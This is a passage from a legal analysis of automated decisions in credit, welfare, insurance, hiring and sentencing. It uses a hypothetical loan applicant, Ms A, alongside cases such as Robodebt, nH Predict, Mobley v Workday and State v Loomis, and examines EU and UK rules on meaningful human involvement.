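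National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* points to a clause in the statute that protects lenders for anything they did in good-faith conformity with an official rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. On that reading, courts would judge this year's refusals by this year's rule even if the old federal rule is later restored. The protection is limited, because judges would still have to decide what good faith and conformity mean here, and the clause wouldn't excuse a breach of state law.

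### Reasons that were the real reasons

A lender that has to justify a refusal can often find another good enough reason in the file. US courts do not let federal agencies defend their decisions this way, under a rule that comes from a dispute over shares in the 1940s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to give a utility company's managers the same conversion terms as other shareholders for shares they had bought during the company's reorganisation. It relied on principles it took from earlier court decisions.

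In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the earlier court rulings the SEC had relied on didn't support its order. The SEC also defended the order with arguments from its own experience, but the Court would judge it only on the grounds the agency had relied on when it made the order, and sent the case back. The SEC reached the same result again, this time basing it on its experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947. An agency may later expand on the reasons it gave, but to rely on new ones it has to make a new decision. English judges are similarly willing to let officials clarify their reasons but reluctant to let them substitute others.

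The Chenery rule doesn't bind private lenders, but Regulation B imposes some similar requirements on them. A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses, it must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. Saying that she fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors that were considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It needn't explain how a factor counted against her, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether it thought she had moved too often or too recently.

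The CFPB's commentary covers an arrangement much like the one Ms A faced. When a lender combines a score with an officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the part the applicant failed. If the score led to the refusal, the officer can't cite something else from the file. If the score put the applicant in a grey band and the officer then refused them, the lender must draw reasons from both the score and the officer's judgement.

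The lender still has some choice over which factors count as principal. The commentary accepts several methods, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, or with the average for everybody. Here is how that might work if the lender used a simple points scorecard:

| Factor | Ms A's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
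|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 15 | 60 | 70 |
| Income | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Either way, the main reason is her repayment record, with a gap of 45 or 55 points. The second reason is length of residence if the lender compares her with people who barely passed (a gap of 10 points, against 5 for income), but income if it compares her with everybody (25 points, against 12 for length of residence). A notice giving either second reason could comply. A separate problem is that neither calculation shows that a stated reason caused the output of a more complicated model.

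In May 2022 a CFPB circular confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with another circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders would still be unwise to use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. The 2022 circular interpreted a duty that is in the regulation itself, and neither the regulation nor its commentary has an exception for models that are hard to explain.

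Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, says the OCC's framework for bank examiners doesn't address AI models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. US consumers already have a legal right to specific reasons, and Crowell & Moring note that using AI doesn't change a bank's existing obligations. Better Markets has a stronger case if its worry is enforcement, since a right to reasons does little for applicants if examiners don't check that the reasons are accurate.

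### What a lender must explain despite trade secrets

European law requires a different kind of explanation. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

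An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should get her data, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this, but a system's complexity doesn't excuse a firm from explaining it.

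The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell Ms A that her estimated risk was 14%, that her risk would have been 6% without the default on her file, and that it approves applicants whose risk is below 10%. She would then know what to dispute without learning anything about the rest of the model.

If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

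This right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* cites the earlier SCHUFA judgment, under which a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender might still argue that its loan officer made the real decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act will make that argument less useful once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to credit scoring. It covers decisions that the organisation using the system (the deployer) bases on the system's output, even if a person took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the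 main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle her to a new decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

### A working route to correction

Under the GDPR, a person subject to a purely automated decision based on a contract or consent can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. The CJEU treated an explanation of the decision as a way to help people exercise these rights, since they can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

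US federal law on refusal notices is weaker on this point because it requires lenders to give reasons but not to reconsider. The notices can still help an applicant find a mistake, because a lender must disclose when it relied on information from outside its own files and the application, such as a credit report. The applicant can then dispute an error with the credit bureau. Colorado is going further. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules that cover both existing and new loans and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

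A complaints process only works if someone can look at new evidence and change the result soon enough for it to matter to the person affected. If Ms A's complaint goes to a clerk who reruns the same model on the same file, she will get the same answer.

### Which duties bind private firms

Public bodies and private lenders can face the same seven questions, but their legal duties differ considerably:

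| Test | Public bodies | Private lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Need a legal power | May refuse unless a law forbids it; the GDPR restricts purely automated decisions |
| Facts | Must make reasonable enquiries; data protection law also applies | Data protection law gives rights of access and correction |
| Criteria | Must fit the purpose of the power | May use any factor that the law doesn't forbid |
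| Suitability | Courts can review it as part of rationality | Partly guidance, with binding rules for some uses |
| Equal treatment | Discrimination law and public-law principles of consistency | Discrimination law |
| Reasons | Chenery for US federal agencies; duties elsewhere vary | Regulation B in the US; the GDPR and Article 86 in the EU |
| Challenge | Judicial review and any statutory appeal | The GDPR for purely automated decisions; state laws such as Colorado's |

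The division isn't absolute. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court applied much of the Wednesbury approach to a private employer. The employer had decided, under a power in an employment contract, that a missing ship's officer had killed himself, which cost his widow a death benefit. The majority found that the employer didn't have good enough evidence. A bank customer might use similar reasoning to challenge a bank's discretionary decision under an existing credit agreement. That reasoning would be little help to Ms A, who was only asking for a contract.

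A private lender may want to apply a particular test even when the law doesn't require it. Judges won't strike down an ordinary commercial refusal for being foolish, but the lender may have to explain the refusal to a regulator or an ombudsman, and to Ms A.

### Does this reward paperwork?

One could object that this approach favours organisations that keep good records over those that make good decisions. A lender with a mediocre model and an excellent legal department could pass, while a competitor that predicts defaults better but keeps poor records could fail. Managers who fear a challenge may also choose a crude rule over a better one because the crude rule is easier to explain. Chenery is awkward for defenders of the approach, because the parties spent another four years on the case and the company's managers ended up with the same terms.

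The objection is strongest against the reasons test and has some force against the challenge test. It is much weaker against the tests of facts, criteria, suitability and equal treatment, because better documents can't fix a failure there. If the default on Ms A's file belongs to another woman, the refusal still rests on a false fact, however fully the letter explains it. If a model predicts badly for self-employed applicants, the lender has to improve it or stop using it on them. Even the reasons test has some substance, because a lender that must state its actual reason will sometimes be embarrassed by it.

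Still, the tests set only a minimum standard, which protects applicants from unjustified refusals. A lender could probably defend a cut-off of either 8% or 12%, and it would need its ordinary measures of accuracy and cost, not the seven questions, to choose the better one. A board that wanted only defensible decisions could get them by approving a cautious model that refuses far too many people.

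### Ms A's refusal

Suppose Ms A's refusal letter gives a default on her credit file as the principal reason. The board approved the model for personal loans, and the officer who signed the letter had the power to approve or refuse her. Past defaults are a lawful criterion. The lender tested the model on similar borrowers last year and applies the same cut-off to everyone. It has also investigated differences between groups and can justify those it found. The stated reason is true, since the default did push her above the cut-off. When she complained, her complaint reached somebody who could reverse the decision.

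The letter accurately described why the lender refused Ms A, but the refusal is not defensible on the facts, because the default belongs to another woman with the same name.

To repair this, the lender should remove the default from her application and score her again with the model version it used at the time. Her estimated risk falls from 14% to 6%, so the lender should offer her the loan on the original terms and confirm in writing that it has withdrawn the refusal. Asking her to reapply would make her wait, and perhaps undergo another credit check, because of a mistake that wasn't hers. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the lender should consider paying the difference. It should also report the error to the credit bureau and look for other applicants whose records the bureau may have mixed up.

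The corrected score might instead have been 11%, still above the cut-off. The lender could then refuse her again, but it would have to make a new decision based on the correct facts and give her the reasons for it, such as a short repayment record. It couldn't defend the original refusal by saying it would have refused her anyway.

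## Which automated decisions failed when challenged, and which one stood?

The lender can correct Ms A's refusal once somebody checks her file, but in the best-known real disputes over automated decisions, the organisations kept defending them, sometimes for years. Courts and official inquiries have found against the Australian and Dutch governments, and a Canadian tribunal has ruled against an airline. Two large US lawsuits, one against a health insurer and one against a supplier of recruitment software, have not reached trial, so much of what follows about them is allegation. Wisconsin's highest court upheld a prison sentence that a judge had passed after seeing a computer-generated risk score.

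### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a year. The system divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

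Averaging annual income works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports earning nothing, then works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for A$6,500 although she owes nothing. An expert who reported to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

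Before the scheme, government officers looked into such discrepancies and could require employers to hand over pay records. Robodebt passed that work to the recipients, who were asked by letter to confirm or correct the figures. This could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they did neither, the software used the average. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes the system as issuing debt notices without human oversight.

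Officials defended averaging as an established practice and pointed out that recipients could always supply better figures. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected the method in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the department didn't appeal those rulings, so they stayed unpublished and helped only the people who had won them. The royal commission also heard that officials had ignored advice that the scheme might not be legal (The New Daily, 2023).

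In 2019 Deanna Amato went to the Federal Court to challenge a government demand for about A$2,750. The government had also seized her tax refund, but when officials finally obtained her pay records, the debt shrank to A$1.48. The government conceded in November, and the court declared the demand invalid because the information behind it could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. The demand failed the tests of both authority and facts, because the law let the government recover only debts people actually owed, and averaged income wasn't enough to establish one.

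By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

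### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why the model had picked an application.

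The score only selected families for investigation. Most of the financial harm came afterwards, because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €100 of her share of the childcare bill had to return all of it. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused standard repayment plans to parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

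The tax authority argued that it needed nationality to check entitlement, because foreign applicants had to be living in the country lawfully. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority could have checked this without using nationality as a risk indicator, and that using it that way was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million the following year. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since been compensating tens of thousands of parents, starting with €30,000 each.

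The selection of families therefore failed the tests of criteria and equal treatment. The repayment demands, however, stood up in court for years, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Until then the tax authority could answer a parent by citing a line of judgments in its favour. Results in court are therefore not a reliable measure of defensibility, since an organisation that has won every case so far may still be treating people unjustly, and the judges may be making the same mistake.

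### nH Predict

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. Many of these insurers have used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million. It belongs to naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

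Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the tool in 2023, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They began with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, the tool estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes from that month recorded severe pain, and she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. A naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days to argue that she no longer qualified for cover.

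Walter spent her life savings while she appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care. The decision failed on the facts because, as in Robodebt, it relied on a figure drawn from a wider pattern instead of a fact about one person. If 16.6 days was the midpoint for patients like her, about half of them would have needed longer. Past stays may also be a poor guide to need because some patients leave early when they can't pay, as the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT.

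Security Health Plan is not part of UnitedHealth, and Walter's case predates the takeover. For the period after it, Ross and Herman obtained internal documents setting targets for naviHealth's case managers, the clinicians who follow patients through their stay. In 2022 the managers had to keep total nursing-home days within 3% of the tool's estimates, and in 2023 within 1%. One manager had 27 patients. If the tool had estimated 17 days for each, the 1% target would have allowed fewer than five extra days across all of them.

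Former employees told STAT that they could be fired for missing the target, and one, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her partly for missing it. UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth gave staff incentives to use the tool to refuse care. It said the target was one measure among several and didn't apply to any individual patient.

In November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that it used nH Predict in place of doctors, and that over 90% of its claim denials are reversed on appeal. Even if that figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, which may well have been the weakest. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), the plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth makes nurses and physicians follow nH Predict's estimate precisely.

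UnitedHealth asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two concern the insurance contract, which promised that the insurer's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions on care. The judge could consider whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise without deciding how much care anyone needed.

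In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they had been promised. On that theory, the company could owe money even to a patient whose denial was medically correct. The case would depend on who had the authority to decide, because the contract named the people who were to do so.

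UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a quite different account. It says the roughly 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve care but may not deny it. Only about 122 medical directors, all physicians, can deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help decide when to review a stay.

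Even if all of that is true, the tool could still matter a great deal, because the coordinators' reviews determine which patients' files reach a medical director, and when. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) allows the plaintiffs to look for evidence of this. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on coordinators' pay, performance reviews and discipline, on the work of its internal AI Review Board, and on whether the designers meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions, but it doesn't require the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company changed its contractor and its tool at the same time, the rise doesn't show which of them was responsible.

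The court did not rule on whether nH Predict decided anyone's cover, leaving that question for a later stage. On 1 September 2026 it allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence rests on a doctrine that limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. At that point the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to certify a class, which they need to sue on behalf of all affected customers.

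### Moffatt v Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words, but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon.

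Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), he found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have followed the link, but it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another.

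The tribunal awarded him C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The suitability test is therefore the closest match, though a loose one, since the chatbot gave information and a human refused the refund. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. Under the airline's argument, any company could escape its promises by having software make them.

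### Mobley v Workday

Workday sells software that large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

In 2024, the court considered two grounds for holding a supplier liable. The first was that Workday acted as an employment agency, which US law covers, but Seyfarth explains that the judge found no support for the claim that it recruited candidates for employers. The second was that Workday acted as an employer's agent, which the law also covers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed that claim to proceed because Mobley had plausibly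 alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional job of rejecting candidates. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) treats the ruling as a landmark.

The judge, much like the ICO, distinguished applying a fixed rule from making a decision. Workday would have been in a stronger position if its software had only applied each employer's criteria mechanically. But Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which amounts to taking part in the decision.

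In May 2025 the court granted preliminary collective certification of the age claim, so other applicants over forty can join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday can still try to show that the applicants' situations are too different. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, but private plaintiffs can still rely on it.

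Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. The judge rejected this on 6 March 2026. In the same order she dismissed the disability claim of another plaintiff, who has cancer and asthma. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, explains that nothing in the complaint showed how software could detect those conditions from a job application. The plaintiffs then added that the tools can pick up signs of illness, such as employment gaps, and on 22 June the judge let the amended claim go ahead. She also kept the claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because nobody had sought permission to add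 it.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The company denies that it does, and says in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* that its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions. Looking only at qualifications would rebut a claim of deliberate discrimination, but not a claim that the software discriminates through proxies, as a credit model can through postcodes. If the plaintiffs prove their case, they will win on the equal treatment test, and a supplier will share liability that its customers may have thought was theirs alone.

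### State v Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and a criminal record. He scored high on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and gave him six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

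Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He couldn't test the score's accuracy because the developer kept the formula secret, the score described a group of offenders rather than him, and it took account of his sex. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016):

- On secrecy, it held that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, since it came from his own answers and public records, and could dispute the result.
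- On the use of group data, it accepted that he might have had a case if the score had determined the sentence. But the judge had given other reasons, including the seriousness of the conduct and Loomis's record, and later said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.
- On sex, it found that including it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it.

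The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that some studies suggest such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. It must also say that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that its makers hadn't designed it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

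The weakest part of the ruling is its reliance on the judge's assurance that the score made no difference. He gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and no one could check it. It also implies that the score was pointless, and if the score did change something, Loomis had good reason to want to see the formula. The court answered that a score can add useful information without deciding the matter, which is reasonable in principle but very hard to verify in a particular case.

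Checking the inputs is also not enough, because Ms A can show that a default isn't hers without learning whether the model gives defaults too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. According to a comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017), the warnings were unlikely to help much, because judges are told to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be.

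Other critics say COMPAS treats Black defendants unfairly. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who had not gone on to reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both can be right. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of those labelled high risk who do, and m the share of reoffenders the label misses. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk is then

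f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose a high-risk label proves right 60% of the time in both groups, and the tool misses 40% of the reoffenders in each. If half of one group reoffends, the tool wrongly labels 40% of that group's non-reoffenders as high risk. If 40% of the other group reoffends, it wrongly labels about 27%. Unless the tool is perfect, all three rates cannot be the same for groups that reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and the Wisconsin court did not make that choice.

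*Loomis* gives lenders little support. The sentence stood because a judge with undoubted authority had given his own reasons for it in open court. Ms A's lender, however, refuses everyone below a cut-off, so her score determined the result, and the officer who signed the letter gave no independent reasons.

### What the cases have in common

UnitedHealth, Workday and the State of Wisconsin all argued that the software had only informed a decision that someone else made. The argument succeeded in Wisconsin, where the appeal judges could read what the sentencing judge had said about the defendant. UnitedHealth's defence will depend on what its medical directors' files contain, not just on whether doctors formally have the final say. It will be similar to Wisconsin's if the files give reasons specific to each patient, and much weaker if they mostly repeat the tool's estimate.

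Organisations can also keep a bad practice going by giving way to the few people who fight it. Australia did not appeal its tribunal defeats and went on averaging. The plaintiffs in Minnesota allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no court reviews them, and that it issues fresh denials to patients who win earlier. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a lawyer describes an insurer that agreed to pay just before her client's third appeal began. Each concession may be fair to the person who receives it, but a lender that cancels Ms A's refusal without looking for others with mixed-up files would be doing much the same thing.

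Ordinary IT and accuracy targets would have done little in most of these cases:

| Case | Deciding test | Better uptime or security? | Better accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Authority and facts | No help | Only by using real fortnightly pay, which would have meant giving up averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Criteria and equal treatment | No help | Nationality would still have been an unlawful indicator |
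| nH Predict | Facts for Walter; authority if the Minnesota plaintiffs win | No help | Fewer patients might lose cover too early, but the contract promised a decision by clinicians |
| Moffatt | Suitability | No help | Would have prevented it |
| Mobley | Equal treatment, if proved | No help | Might not help, since a model that accurately predicts past hiring can repeat its bias |
| Loomis | The sentence passed | No help | Would have answered some critics, but not the complaint about secrecy |

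Better uptime would have made Robodebt worse, because the system would have sent out more false debts.

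## When does the law count a human as having taken part?

The loan officer's signature may affect which rights Ms A has. In the EU and Britain, the special safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no human took a real part in the decision. When they apply, she can put her side of the case, have a person review it and contest the result. When a human did take part, she keeps her general rights to see and correct her data, but the lender doesn't owe her those safeguards. An applicant could therefore be worse off with a careless officer than with no officer, unless courts and regulators can disregard the careless officer's involvement.

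Regulation B requires US lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision.

### What "solely" means in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing any decision that assessed a person's behaviour on automated processing alone. An EU directive of 1995 extended the idea beyond the courts.

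Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee only presses a key or approves every score, so a firm cannot avoid the article that way. In the authorities' view, the human has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, rather than a right that each person must claim. According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU has since agreed. A lender can therefore breach the ban even if nobody complains.

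In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A firm could then rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The change would help lenders, who often rely on that exception. It doesn't appear to have become law, since in mid-October 2026 Rijo still described the original article as in force.

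### SCHUFA and the score that decides

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

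The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records that the German court hearing OQ's case saw a gap in the law that could leave her unable to get an explanation she was entitled to. If only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the judges relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They did not say what percentage would be enough. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had proposed a similar test, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, but he also referred to the lender's "consistent practice", so a single refusal that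 happened to follow a low score would not meet his test.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference because staff followed the score in almost every case. That is a natural reading, since the CJEU treated the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score, before any bank employee saw it.

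However, the test doesn't distinguish between staff who sign whatever the software recommends and staff who read each file carefully and find that the score is nearly always right. A bank might refuse 99% of applicants with poor scores in either case. An agency with a very good score could therefore fall under Article 22 because its customers have good reason to trust the score.

It is also unclear how widely the ruling applies. SCHUFA passed its score to another company, whereas Ms A's lender runs its own model and can explain it. Her case leaves no gap in legal protection for a court to close, so the court might ask only whether the officer took a meaningful part in the refusal.

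### Uber, Ola and the burden of proof

In 2023, judges in Amsterdam had to decide whether humans had taken part, in the legal sense, when Uber cut off several drivers in Britain and Portugal from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had investigated the software's alerts, and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A district court had accepted this account in 2021.

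The Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had failed to prove that its employees' part in cutting off drivers was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before cutting them off. A company that has two people approve such a decision still needs evidence of what each of them did.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company, and required it to explain automated decisions, including deductions from drivers' earnings. Ola had made the deductions without staff involvement, so that part of the case was easier to decide.

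In a separate case in August 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed some with low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, passed on the complaints. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the fine to the complete absence of human intervention.

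Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. If the courts accept the AP's account, the case will show that having no reviewer can lead to a large fine, but it will give little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has tried to answer that second question in guidance. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), explains that the scarcity of precedents makes the task harder. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that in the final version, published in July 2025, the AP expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

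This could change the outcome for Ms A. The model's input might be a single field recording that she has a default. An officer who checks only the inputs will find the field filled in and the score correctly calculated. The officer has to open the credit report and compare dates of birth or addresses, which the model may never have used, to discover that the default belongs to another woman.

### The UK's new rules

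Britain replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the UK GDPR, now has four articles in its place:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.
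- Article 22B keeps a restriction on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated and based at least partly on personal data, including those that Article 22B permits. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.
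- Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations that say which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve them.

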